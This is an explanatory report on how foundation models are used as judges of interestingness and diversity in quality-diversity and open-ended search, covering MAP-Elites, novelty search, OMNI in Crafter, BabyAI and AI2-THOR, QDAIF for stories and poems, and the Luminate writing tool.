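# Asking foundation models what is interesting, in place of diversity measures chosen by hand

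## Diversity axes and the people who choose them

Scientists and engineers use search algorithms to find good designs in spaces too large to check one by one, such as the space of all possible drug molecules. Most of these algorithms return only the best design found. Quality-diversity search returns a collection of designs that differ from one another, each good of its kind. A drug company, for example, might want to see the most effective molecule at every combination of size and production cost.

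Diversity methods need a definition of what counts as different. For most of the field's history, a person provided it by choosing a few measurable properties along which the results had to vary. Since 2023, several research groups have handed part of this decision to foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad, mostly human-made data and usable for many tasks.

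### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave the first detailed description of MAP-Elites, a very simple quality-diversity algorithm that many later systems extend. The user supplies a measure of quality, say a robot's speed, and a few diversity axes, say its height and weight. A diversity axis is a measured property along which the search must spread its results; many papers call it a behavior descriptor. The program cuts each axis into intervals, so that the axes together form a grid of cells, and places a first batch of random designs in the cells where they belong. This stored collection is the archive. The program then repeats four steps:

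1. Pick a stored design at random.
2. Make a varied copy of it, by changing it at random or by mixing it with another stored design.
3. Measure the copy's quality and its position on the axes, usually in a simulator.
4. If the cell at that position is empty, store the copy there. If a design already sits in the cell, keep the better of the two and discard the other.

The loop ends when time runs out or the archive is full enough. Some cells may stay empty, either because no robot of that height and weight can exist or because the search never finds one.

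The table shows how three turns of the loop change an invented archive of six cells. A robot's quality is the number of metres it walks in a minute.

| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 7 | empty |
| Heavy | 2 | empty, then 1 | 3, then 5 |

In the first turn, the program copies the short, heavy robot and lengthens the copy's legs. The copy is heavy and of medium height. It walks only 1 metre, but the program keeps it because its cell is empty. Next, an altered copy of the 7-metre robot is tall and heavy and walks 5 metres, so it replaces the 3-metre robot in that cell. Another copy of the 7-metre robot stays light and of medium height and walks 6 metres. The program discards it because its parent holds the same cell and walks farther. The archive has now kept a robot that walks 1 metre and discarded one that walks 6, as intended, because a robot competes only with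 others in its own cell.

The usual measure of such a search is the QD score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) explain in *Quality Diversity*. It adds up the quality of the best result in each cell, counting empty cells as zero. The score of the archive above rises from 4 + 7 + 2 + 3 = 16 to 4 + 7 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 19. The best single robot walks 7 metres throughout, so there is no improvement by the standards of ordinary optimization.

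Keeping weak designs can help even when only the best one matters. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of good designs and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, which a search for performance alone might never have reached. In one of their tests, small neural networks had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. They published these results in a draft and warned that the data were preliminary.

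The QD score gives every cell the same weight, though, so it rewards a search for covering the differences the axes record but not for finding any others.

### The axes are somebody's decision

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used MAP-Elites to breed two-dimensional walking robots built of point masses and oscillating springs. Quality was the distance a robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. The axes were height, width and mass, each divided into 12 intervals, which gives 1,728 cells. The language model's role was to create variations by editing the short Python programs that described the robots. From most of the hand-written starting designs, the search filled nearly the whole grid in about a million evaluations.

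Researchers, not the model, chose height, width and mass as the grid's axes. These are easy to measure and give a rough idea of a robot's build, but walking robots also differ in how many legs they have, whether they are symmetrical, and whether they hop or crawl. A hopper and a crawler of the same height, width and mass fall into the same cell, and the program deletes the slower one, however unusual its gait. A researcher interested in gaits would have chosen different axes and ended up with a different collection of robots.

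Researchers often arrive at their axes by trial and error. For *EvoRobogami* (2022), a system for designing legged robots, the team ran a small number of tests and chose body length and the spread of leg lengths. They rejected candidates including average leg length, maximum leg length and total volume because these were less closely related to how well the robots performed. In other cases, researchers choose an axis because they want to see more of a particular feature. Mouret and Clune describe earlier work by Clune and colleagues on soft robots, in which the evolved robots hardly ever contained a stiff, bone-like material, whatever the researchers tried. They could have rewarded bone directly, but that might have produced too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. Using the amount of bone as an axis let them look at the best robot at each level.

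A poor choice of axes can make a search fail. Pugh and colleagues evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes full of deceptive dead ends, and compared two ways of telling the robots apart. One recorded where a robot ended up. The other recorded which way it mostly faced (north, east, south or west) during each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns. In the hardest maze, only one of the algorithms that sorted robots by facing direction reached the goal, in two of its 20 runs. All of them did worse than a plain search that rewarded closeness to the goal, while every algorithm that used end points did better than the plain search. A search that keeps finding new end points will eventually reach the goal, but a search can collect every pattern of facing directions without leaving the first dead end.

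The experimenters wanted to collect variety in driving style, which they measured by facing direction. In the easiest maze, algorithms driven by end points alone collected less of this variety, so end points were not a full replacement for facing direction. Searching with both measures at once was usually the best compromise. An axis is used both to describe the differences people care about and to guide the search somewhere useful, and the same axis may be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

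A program can also compute the axes from data, but *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) notes that people had selected them by hand in the vast majority of published work.

### Search without a goal

Hand-picked axes are a bigger problem for researchers who want open-ended search, which has no final goal and should keep producing new and worthwhile things. Its model is natural evolution, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe in *Open-endedness* as a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of living nature and still shows no sign of stopping. They hoped for programs that would do the same for architecture, music or algorithms. Existing programs stop finding new things much sooner. A grid of 1,728 cells has room for only 1,728 robots, and once the cells hold good ones, there is little left to find.

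The field needed a way to tell whether a system was still inventing things or merely changing. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements for this, called "activity statistics". Geb, an artificial world in which simulated creatures compete, later passed the strictest version of the test. Stanley and colleagues report that this result satisfied hardly anyone. People who watched such worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other, and not much else. Stanley and colleagues suspect this is partly because innovation depends on a point of view. Bicycle gears, for example, are a good invention only in a world with hills, and only for someone who wants to climb them.

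Another approach was to reward novelty itself. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, presented novelty search, which ignores the goal altogether and favors whatever differs most from what the search has already seen. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors among current and past candidates:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbors, and dist is a measure of difference that the researcher has to choose to suit the problem. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the distance between the points where the robots ended up. In a maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search found the way out in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40.

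Then they removed two of the outer walls. Robots could now wander into the empty space around the maze, where each new stopping place counted as novel but did not help the search find a way through the corridors. Novelty search solved this version in 5 runs out of 100. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 out of 100, so the experiment is not evidence for going back to fixed goals. It does show that a novelty formula can lead a search to collect trivial variations when they are easy to produce and endless.

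A large space of possible behaviors does not cause this by itself. When Lehman and Stanley described each run by 200 positions along the robot's path, 400 numbers in all, novelty search in the walled maze did about as well as before. The formula could not judge which behaviors were interesting, but the walls blocked most easy variations, and the search tried simple controllers before complicated ones.

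*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews the problems with other formulas. A program can count how often it has encountered each thing and prefer the rare ones, but in a large world almost everything is rare, and the result then depends on which things the program groups together. A program that prefers whatever it predicts badly can get stuck watching television static, which stays unpredictable even though the program can learn nothing from it. Measures of how much the program has learned avoid this problem, but they can be calculated only after the learning has happened, and an open-ended search has to choose beforehand where to direct its effort.

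### A definition that needs an observer

The static suggests that novelty should count only if there is something in it to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, built a formal definition on this idea: a system is open-ended for an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Write L(t, T) for the observer's average error in predicting product number T after having seen the first t products. The two conditions are then:

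- **Novel:** for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). If the observer stopped learning today, there would always be something harder to predict further on.
- **Learnable:** whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). The more the observer has seen, the better it predicts what comes next.

Television static is not novel, because an observer soon learns its statistics, and after that it gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a random, unrelated channel, each switch may be surprising, but the sequence is not learnable, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

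Both conditions necessarily refer to an observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but learns nothing from any of them. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and learns from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands the designs but may find none of them new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student. The measure of error also reflects a judgment about what is interesting, since an observer who scores predictions of wing shape and ignores paint has already decided that paint does not matter. The definition thus leaves the observer to determine what is interesting, and for practical purposes Hughes and colleagues would have people as the observers.

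Researchers still disagree about how to define open-ended learning. According to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), the field has no rigorous definition. The paper proposes asking whether a learner must keep taking in useful information at a steady rate to keep improving. This approach doesn't need an observer, but someone still has to decide what counts as improvement.

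### The proposal of 2023

If people are the observers who matter, they could in principle judge the candidates themselves, but a search that makes thousands an hour would quickly exhaust them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking a language model instead. It objects to formulas in general, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even learning progress, which picks tasks by how fast an agent's success rate is changing, could leave a household robot rearranging the silverware forever, because it can still learn each new arrangement.

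Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people "naturally write about what they find interesting or boring". Zhang and colleagues argued that such a model has absorbed human notions of what is worthwhile and new, including the parts nobody has managed to put into a formula, so a program can describe the options to the model and ask which are interesting. They call a model in this role a model of interestingness. In this report, a judge is any foundation model that a program asks whether something is interesting, new or good.

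Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but question how widely it will apply. In their view, the judge selects what a human would want to learn next, and a machine with different knowledge and a different way of learning may benefit more from something else. They also doubt that the judge can tell promising directions from dead ends in fields that human intuition has not yet reached. They assume that the judge has human taste, which Zhang and colleagues present as the method's advantage.

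That matters for science-only AI, a proposal from AI safety for systems that are capable in science and engineering but kept, as far as possible, from learning about people. A system that cannot predict people should find it harder to manipulate them. It would still have to choose the few experiments and designs worth pursuing from endless possibilities. If the best available way to choose is to ask a model trained on human writing, does that model bring human purposes back into a system whose builders meant to leave them out? And could the builders get the same judgment from anywhere else?

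## OMNI: a language model filters out boring tasks

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) is a method for choosing which tasks an agent practices next. The agent is a neural network that acts in a simulated world and learns from the rewards it gets for completing tasks. When there are many possible tasks, choosing at random wastes most of the training on tasks that the agent has already mastered or has no chance of completing. OMNI therefore uses a formula to estimate which tasks the agent can currently learn. A language model then picks out the interesting ones, by which Zhang and colleagues roughly mean tasks that are worth learning and sufficiently new.

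Zhang and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to argue against using a formula for interest. A formula can only measure something that usually goes along with interest, such as rarity or surprise, and a search that maximizes it will eventually find cases that score high but aren't interesting, as novelty search did outside the maze. People can recognize what is interesting without being able to define it, which Zhang and colleagues compare to US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it."

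Zhang and colleagues apply the same argument to their own judge, since a language model's verdict is also a measure. A search that optimized hard enough for favorable verdicts might find tasks that the model labels interesting but people don't. Their main experiment runs little risk of this, because the model only sorts a fixed list of tasks and the system can't generate new ones that exploit its mistakes.

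### How OMNI measures learning progress

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) developed the formula for what is learnable. It trained an agent in the video game Minecraft to fetch any of 107 items on command, from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require others first, so the order of practice matters a lot.

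The change in an agent's success rate on a task is a better guide to what it should practice than the success rate itself, because the change falls to zero when there is nothing left to learn. A program could instead choose tasks with a middling success rate, since these seem neither too easy nor too hard, but Kanitscheider and colleagues give an example where this fails. The agent can collect jungle planks only if the game starts in a jungle. If one game in five does, the success rate can never exceed 20%, and the program will go on scheduling a task that the agent has already learned perfectly.

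That change is hard to measure, because success rates are noisy. A comparison of two moments close together mostly picks up luck, while a comparison of two distant moments misses what happened recently. Kanitscheider and colleagues solved this by comparing a fast and a slow moving average. OMNI uses their method and adds a correction for chance. For each task, the program does the following:

1. **Correct for chance.** Test the agent now and then to get its success rate s, and compute p = (s − r) / (1 − r), where r is the success rate of an agent that acts at random. An agent no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.
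2. **Update the fast average.** F becomes (1 − α)·F + α·p, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest test counts.
3. **Update the slow average.** S becomes (1 − α)·S + α·F. It smooths the fast average a second time, so it lags behind.
4. **Reweight and compare.** Learning progress is |f(F) − f(S)|, where f(x) = 0.9x / (x + 0.1·(1 − 2x)).

The function f stretches the lower end of the scale. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but moves 0.1 up to 0.5. If a task's slow average is 5% and its fast average is 10%, its learning progress is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If the averages are 90% and 95%, its learning progress is only 0.006, although the difference is also five percentage points. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that could do many things at least occasionally, and cared little about making it perfect at a few.

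Because step 4 takes the absolute value, a falling success rate counts as much as a rising one. When only improvements counted, the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. For example, when it got better at finding saplings, the program gave it more practice on the surface. It then improved at other surface tasks and got even more practice there, while it forgot how to mine. When drops also count, the program schedules mining again as soon as the agent starts to get worse at it.

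Finally, the program turns learning progress into sampling weights, which set how often it picks each task. Kanitscheider and colleagues put 90% of the weight on roughly the 20% of tasks with the most progress. Their agent learned 82 of the 107 items, compared with 17 when it practiced all items equally often. Much of that gain came from an extra reward for collecting items the agent had not yet mastered. With this reward and no measure of learning progress, it learned about 70 items. OMNI does not use the extra reward. Kanitscheider and colleagues plotted only one run of each version because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they report that results varied little between runs.

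Minecraft's designers had thought all 107 of these items worth putting into the game. The list had no separate entries for fetching two pieces of dirt, three pieces of dirt and so on. An agent can make progress on each of those tasks, and a program that selects tasks only by progress will let it train on them.

### What the judge decides

OMNI prompts a language model with a few worked examples of choosing interesting tasks and a list of the tasks the agent already does well, then asks what people would typically find interesting to learn next. The model divides the tasks into interesting and boring ones, and this division can change during training as the agent's skills change.

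The program then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The table shows an invented example with three tasks.

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Verdict | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 5 wood | 0.5 | boring | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.3 | interesting | 0.3 | 0.599 |
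| Collect coal | 0.2 | interesting | 0.2 | 0.400 |

If tasks were chosen by learning progress alone, the agent would spend half its time collecting wood in batches of five. When the language model's labels of interesting and boring are also used, it does so about once in a thousand tries. The two interesting tasks keep their ratio of three to two, because the labels don't affect how the program ranks tasks within a group.

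Labeling a task "boring" only postpones it. Once the agent has mastered the pickaxe and the coal, its learning progress on them drops to zero, and the rescaling shifts all the practice back to the batches of wood. The labels also can't push the agent into tasks that are far too hard, because a task on which it makes no progress gets almost no weight, even if it is labeled interesting.

### The test in Crafter

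The main experiment used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The landscape is different every time, and the agent sees a small image of the nine-by-nine grid of squares around it. The program gives the agent a task in words and a reward of 1 for completing it. As in Minecraft, tasks build on each other. The agent needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, and it needs that pickaxe to mine stone.

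Crafter has 22 tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed enemies and hunger from the game, kept the 15 tasks unrelated to survival, and counted these as interesting. As distractions, they added 90 boring tasks that repeat interesting ones, such as "collect N wood" with N from 2 to 10, and 1,023 tasks that stand for things far beyond the agent's abilities. The program records a success rate of zero for all 1,023.

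The OMNI paper compared three ways of choosing what to practice, with ten runs each: uniform random choice, learning progress alone, and OMNI with GPT-3 as the judge. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned. The row for boring tasks is the difference between the other two rows.

| | Uniform | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| The 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
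| The 90 boring tasks | about 1 | about 46 | about 68 |

Uniform sampling does poorly because 1,023 of the 1,128 tasks on the list are impossible, so an agent that picks at random spends 91% of its practice on them. Learning progress alone filters these out, since a success rate that stays at zero never changes. The judge's contribution is therefore the difference between the second and third columns.

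### How much of the result comes from the labels

OMNI both proposes the method and defines what counts as success. It chooses the 15 interesting tasks, makes up the boring ones, and provides the examples that show GPT-3 how to tell them apart. The result of 14 interesting tasks against 9 shows that GPT-3 could follow the examples, but it is roughly what one would expect if the examples teach the model to reject repeats and the score rewards an agent for avoiding them.

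The count of all tasks is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. OMNI's agent learned 82 tasks against 55. It also learned more of the boring tasks, though it rarely practiced them while there were interesting ones to learn, probably because the boring tasks are built out of the interesting ones. An agent that spends its time collecting wood in batches may never reach iron. If it moves on to iron first, it can also learn to collect iron in batches, which OMNI allows it to practice once it has run out of interesting tasks.

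This advantage depends on how Zhang and colleagues made the list. If the boring tasks had little in common with the interesting ones, an agent that neglected them would probably learn fewer of them. Even so, the result suggests that when a list is full of near-copies, an agent benefits from skipping them at first, and that a language model can recognize them without anyone writing a rule.

Zhang and colleagues did write such a rule, for comparison. They designed an oracle by hand that sorts the tasks the way they thought correct, and ran OMNI with it in place of GPT-3. The two versions performed almost equally well, so GPT-3 did nearly as well as the test could measure, but the test couldn't show whether some other judge would be better than the oracle. Somebody who can write an oracle for a list of tasks also doesn't need a language model to sort it, and OMNI is meant for lists where nobody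 can write one.

The appendices also report a much simpler judge based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. For example, "collect 4 wood" is very near to "collect wood". This judge did as well as GPT-3 on the numerical repeats. The main Crafter test therefore seems to have required only the ability to recognize similar task descriptions, and very little knowledge of what people enjoy or value.

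In one of two harder versions of the test, Zhang and colleagues added compound tasks, which combine several tasks in a single instruction. The embedding judge did worse than GPT-3 on this version. Similar wording is a weaker clue when a new instruction consists entirely of familiar parts, and a judge has to work out whether doing them together would teach the agent anything.

In the other version, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, so that the same task appeared on the list under different names. GPT-3 did not judge these tasks well enough at first, and OMNI did not reliably beat learning progress alone, counted over all tasks, until they rewrote the prompt. GPT-3's trouble with synonyms is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. The rewrite matters more because the researchers saw that GPT-3's judgments were not the ones they wanted and changed its instructions until it did better,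 so some of the taste in the final system came directly from them and not from GPT-3's training text.

None of the Crafter tests made the judge choose between different kinds of tasks. All 15 original tasks counted as interesting, so it didn't matter whether the model preferred coal to a stone sword. Zhang and colleagues describe an interesting task as both new and worthwhile, but Crafter tested only whether the judge could recognize what was new. Hughes and colleagues later cited OMNI for the more general claim that foundation models "capture human notions of interestingness" because they have learned from so much human data. That may well be true, but results on tasks such as collecting wood are weak evidence for it.

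### A grid world and a kitchen

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in two more worlds, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. In the BabyAI benchmark, an agent moves around a small grid of rooms and follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball", sometimes opening a locked door on the way. The agent learned 1 task with uniform sampling, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI.

BabyAI already includes near-copies of tasks. Its objects are keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colors, so the instruction to go to an object has 24 versions. This makes BabyAI a somewhat more natural test than Crafter, where Zhang and colleagues had to add the repeats. However, the numbers are small, and the language model was again sorting a finite list.

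The third world, AI2-THOR, is a realistic three-dimensional simulation of rooms for training household robots. In its kitchen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose tasks for the agent to learn instead of choosing them from a list, because the number of possible tasks is infinite and a program can't give each one a weight. The agent learned 13 tasks with OMNI, 2 with learning progress, and none with uniform sampling.

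In Crafter, GPT-3 could only filter out tasks that someone else had written, whereas in the kitchen GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself, which is closer to what open-ended search needs. Its proposals were clearly of some use, since the agent could learn a good number of them. But the number of learned tasks doesn't measure whether people would find them interesting, and a model could raise it by proposing tasks that are easy and slightly dull. The kitchen itself was still designed by people. Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later removed that limit with OMNI-EPIC, in which a model writes whole environments.

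### Which GPT-3 was it?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the judge's sense of what is interesting to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Most models that the public uses then go through preference training, which rewards them for answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer. If the judge in Crafter was only pretrained, its judgments are evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. If it also went through preference training, some of its sense of what is interesting may have come from the people who rated its answers.

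The paper calls the model only "Davinci GPT-3", which could refer to several models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, which announces the withdrawal of older models, lists plain "davinci" as a base model, separately from text-davinci-001, 002 and 003. Base models have only been pretrained, and OpenAI's documentation for a later replacement, *davinci-002*, confirms that models of this line are not trained to follow instructions. The text-davinci models were trained further, and for text-davinci-003 this training included rewards based on human preferences.

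The name fits the base model best. So does the style of the prompt, because it gives worked examples and a base model mainly continues patterns. But Zhang and colleagues say they chose the most advanced language model available when they ran the experiments, which would fit one of the later versions. The price in their appendix, $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), doesn't identify the version, as Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing* lists the same price for text-davinci. We therefore can't tell from the Crafter result whether pretraining alone is enough. We can't tell from the BabyAI and kitchen results either, because those experiments used GPT-4, which had gone through preference training.

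OpenAI withdrew all of these GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024, and stopped offering GPT-4 to developers in October 2026, so nobody can repeat the experiments with the original models. But Zhang and colleagues published GPT-3's saved outputs along with their code. Anyone can still use those outputs to train a Crafter agent, or read them to see which tasks the model classified as boring.

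## Quality-diversity through AI feedback: a model sorts stories along axes people named

OMNI's judge sorted tasks into interesting and boring. A quality-diversity search needs finer distinctions, because it has to place each result in a particular cell of its grid. A simulator can measure a robot's height and weight, but nobody has a reliable formula for how romantic or frightening a story is, which largely kept these searches out of creative writing.

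In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) kept the MAP-Elites loop but used language models to write new texts, score their quality and place them on the diversity axes.

### How the loop works with stories

In the main example, the program collects short stories about a spy and a politician along an axis from romance to horror, which the researchers cut into 20 cells. They start it off with three hand-written examples that cover different parts of the axis. The program then repeats four steps:

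1. **Write.** Put a few stored stories one after another into a prompt that introduces them as random examples, and let a language model continue. The model tends to continue the pattern with another story of the same sort.
2. **Score.** Ask a second model whether the new text is a good story on the topic, "yes" or "no". The program looks up how probable each answer is and turns the comparison into a quality score between 0 and 1. The more probable "yes" is compared with "no", the higher the score.
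3. **Place.** Ask the second model whether the story is romance or horror, and use the probabilities of the two answers as the story's position on the axis.
4. **Store.** Keep or discard the story by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

Using probabilities turns a question with two possible answers into a continuous scale. The middle of the scale is ambiguous because both answers may be about equally probable for a story that mixes romance and horror or for one that contains neither.

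The second model, the judge, had extra training to follow instructions, as did GPT-4 in OMNI's kitchen. The judge's assessments therefore can't show how much a model learns about stories from pretraining alone.

### Why the cells are uneven

MAP-Elites usually cuts an axis into equal intervals. Bradley and colleagues found that equal steps in the judge's probabilities didn't correspond to equal changes in the texts, so they made the intervals narrow near both ends of the scale and wide in the middle. When they read the resulting texts, they found that the uneven intervals matched people's sense of difference better.

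An example in the appendix shows how uneven the cells are. One of the comparison methods needed to measure distances between texts, so Bradley and colleagues stretched the scale until all 20 cells had the same width of 0.05. For a text with position v in a cell that runs from a to b, and with n cells below it, the new position is:

(n + (v − a) / (b − a)) / 20

A text at 0.35 is in the middle of the tenth cell, which runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so it moves to (9 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.475. A text at 0.9975 is in the middle of the last cell, which runs from 0.995 to 1, so it moves to (19 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.975. The tenth cell is 60 times as wide as the last one. Texts at 0.25 and 0.45 therefore compete for the same place in the archive, while texts at 0.994 and 0.996 fall in different cells and can both stay.

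Even though a model measured the stories, people still decided how much two of them must differ to count as different. This decision also affects the QD score.

### The computed scores

Bradley and colleagues tested the method on opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, which they sorted from negative to positive. They also tested it on the spy stories, which they sorted by genre, by ending (happy or tragic), or by both on a ten-by-ten grid. Each run produced 2,000 texts, and they repeated each experiment five times.

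The method got a higher QD score than four simpler methods in every case. On the two-axis grid it scored about 84 out of 100. One of the simpler methods kept only the 100 texts rated highest for quality, whatever their kind, and built new texts from those. Its QD score was not significantly better than sending the same prompt repeatedly, so selecting for quality alone did not produce a good variety of texts.

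Another comparison measured novelty with a formula instead of a judge, and rejected any text whose wording was too similar to an earlier text's. This filled more cells than several other methods, but the texts were poor and the QD score stayed low. Also requiring a minimum quality score from the judge improved the result a lot.

But the QD score favors the new method because the program computes it from the same judgments that guide the search. A search would also score highly if it found texts that the judge overrates.

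### What human readers thought

Six people, drawn from the paper's co-authors and selected colleagues, read 140 of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them read each text, for a total of 280 annotations. Each reader rated the text's quality from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category, such as romance, horror or neither.

The judge and a human reader agreed on the category 73% of the time, the same rate as two human readers. Where both readers chose the same category, the judge agreed with them in 82% of cases, and in 95% if that category wasn't "neither". Some of the texts were easy to classify, because the researchers took two of the five in each set from the far ends of the axis where possible. But for broad categories like these, the judge seems to have been a good substitute for a human reader.

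The study gives much weaker support to the search itself. Bradley and colleagues computed a human QD score for each set of five texts. They averaged the ratings in each category that a reader found in the set, added the averages, and scaled the sum so that the maximum is 1. The table shows the results.

| Method | Opinions | Stories by genre | Stories by ending | Average | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
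| Quality-diversity search | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 3.900 |
| Same prompt every time | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.767 | 4.133 |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.500 | 0.696 | 3.500 |
| Keep only the best texts | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 3.533 |
| Build on any earlier text | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.533 | 0.606 | 3.300 |

The search beat the fixed prompt by 0.005 on average, but readers gave the fixed prompt's texts higher ratings. For opinions, the fixed prompt got a perfect score and the search came fourth of five. Each score is based on only five texts, so these differences could easily be luck. The fixed prompt also benefited from the judge, which sorted all 2,000 texts from each method before the researchers picked five for the readers. The study therefore compares ways of producing texts for the judge to sort, and finds no clear advantage for the search over the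 fixed prompt.

The hand-written examples mattered more. When Bradley and colleagues started the search without them, the average human QD score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and the average rating from 3.9 to 2.2, but the computed QD score hardly changed. The examples had evidently guided the search toward qualities people value that the judge's scores didn't measure.

The judge's quality scores rose with the readers' ratings over most of the scale, but between 0.995 and 1 the two were no longer correlated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that raise the score without improving the text. The OMNI paper predicted this problem from Goodhart's law. It probably gets worse the longer the search runs, because more texts then compete at scores above 0.995, where a higher score no longer indicates better quality.

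### Embeddings as a cheaper judge

In Crafter, a judge based on embeddings recognized numerical repeats as well as GPT-3 did. Bradley and colleagues also tried using embeddings to judge the opinions about vegetables. They measured how much closer each text's embedding was to that of a sentence such as "This is a positive opinion" than to that of its negative counterpart, and used the difference as the text's position on the axis. For quality, they measured how close the text was to a short description of the topic.

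They ran the search in four versions, each with both kinds of judge. Readers preferred the results of the language model every time:

| Version of the search | Human QD score with embeddings | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no examples | 0.242 | 0.350 |
| Standard, hand-written examples | 0.308 | 0.617 |
| Slower changes, no examples | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| Slower changes, hand-written examples | 0.500 | 0.739 |

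The embedding judge failed mostly at rating quality. The texts it scored highest nearly repeated the topic description, which is the easiest way to be similar to it. It did better at telling positive from negative opinions, where its ratings matched readers' only slightly less often than the language model's did. These results again rest on five texts per score, but they suggest that similarity to a description is a poor measure of a text's quality.

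### Poems by GPT-4

For poems, Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. They sorted the poems by five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 picked the closest genre and tone for each poem and rated it from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score across the 25 combinations is 250. To vary a stored poem, the program asked GPT-4 to write a new one inspired by it, in a different genre and tone.

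After 200 poems, the search had a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for asking for 200 poems without further direction and 99 for rewriting only the starting poem. The search still left some cells empty, including limericks. Bradley and colleagues then told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This helped, but it scored about the same as asking for a new poem in a random genre and tone each time.

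Once somebody has written down the 25 kinds of poem, a capable model seems able to produce most of the variety on request. Rewriting is still useful because a new poem can keep images and ideas from its parent, and a user can steer the result. But all the scores came from GPT-4, and the blind study didn't include the poems.

### People still chose what to vary

In all these experiments, the researchers named the axes. Bradley and colleagues write that the method "still requires specified definitions of diversity axes". If a user asks for stories that range from romance to horror, the search will not deliberately look for both first-person and third-person stories, though a writer may care just as much about point of view.

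An unsuitable axis can also make the stories worse. Bradley and colleagues tried sorting the stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero. Many of the resulting stories concentrated on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters, which the axis didn't measure but most people would want from a story about a spy and a politician. This is probably because a story almost entirely about the spy leaves no doubt about who the hero is.

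They propose solving this by asking a language model for the axes too. The program would describe the search and its existing axes to the model, then ask for a new axis that people would find interesting and a question for measuring it. They cite OMNI as a reason to expect useful suggestions.

Their appendix on the subject tests the more limited question of whether a search can take on a new axis halfway through. Some runs started with genre alone and added the ending after 1,000 of the 2,000 stories, and others did the reverse. On the full grid of genre and ending, these runs scored nearly as well as runs that used both axes from the start, and much better than runs with only one. Their best story was also usually better than that of the runs that started with both. When runs replaced one axis with the other instead, switching from ending to genre helped a lot, but switching from genre to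 ending made no notable difference.

The researchers had chosen both axes beforehand, without suggestions from a model. The experiment shows that an archive can gain an axis without starting again, as the proposal would require, but not whether a model would suggest a good axis.

### Models that propose axes for text

Other researchers had models propose the axes for text themselves, though mostly outside quality-diversity search. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a writing tool that first asks a language model how the answers to a request could differ. For a story about a rabbit, the model proposed plot, setting, genre, character type, tone and originality, along with values for each, such as forest and underwater for setting. The tool then picks combinations of values at random, has the model write a story for each, and lets the user arrange the stories along any axis.

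Fourteen professional writers tried the tool and rated the proposed axes. All 14 found them useful, 13 relevant and 10 accurate. One said the tool had made them think about the level of empathy in a text, which they had never considered. The writers could also add their own axes to the model's list. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts had trouble listing the important dimensions of their own field. A model may therefore be able to remind people of differences they care about but wouldn't have named.

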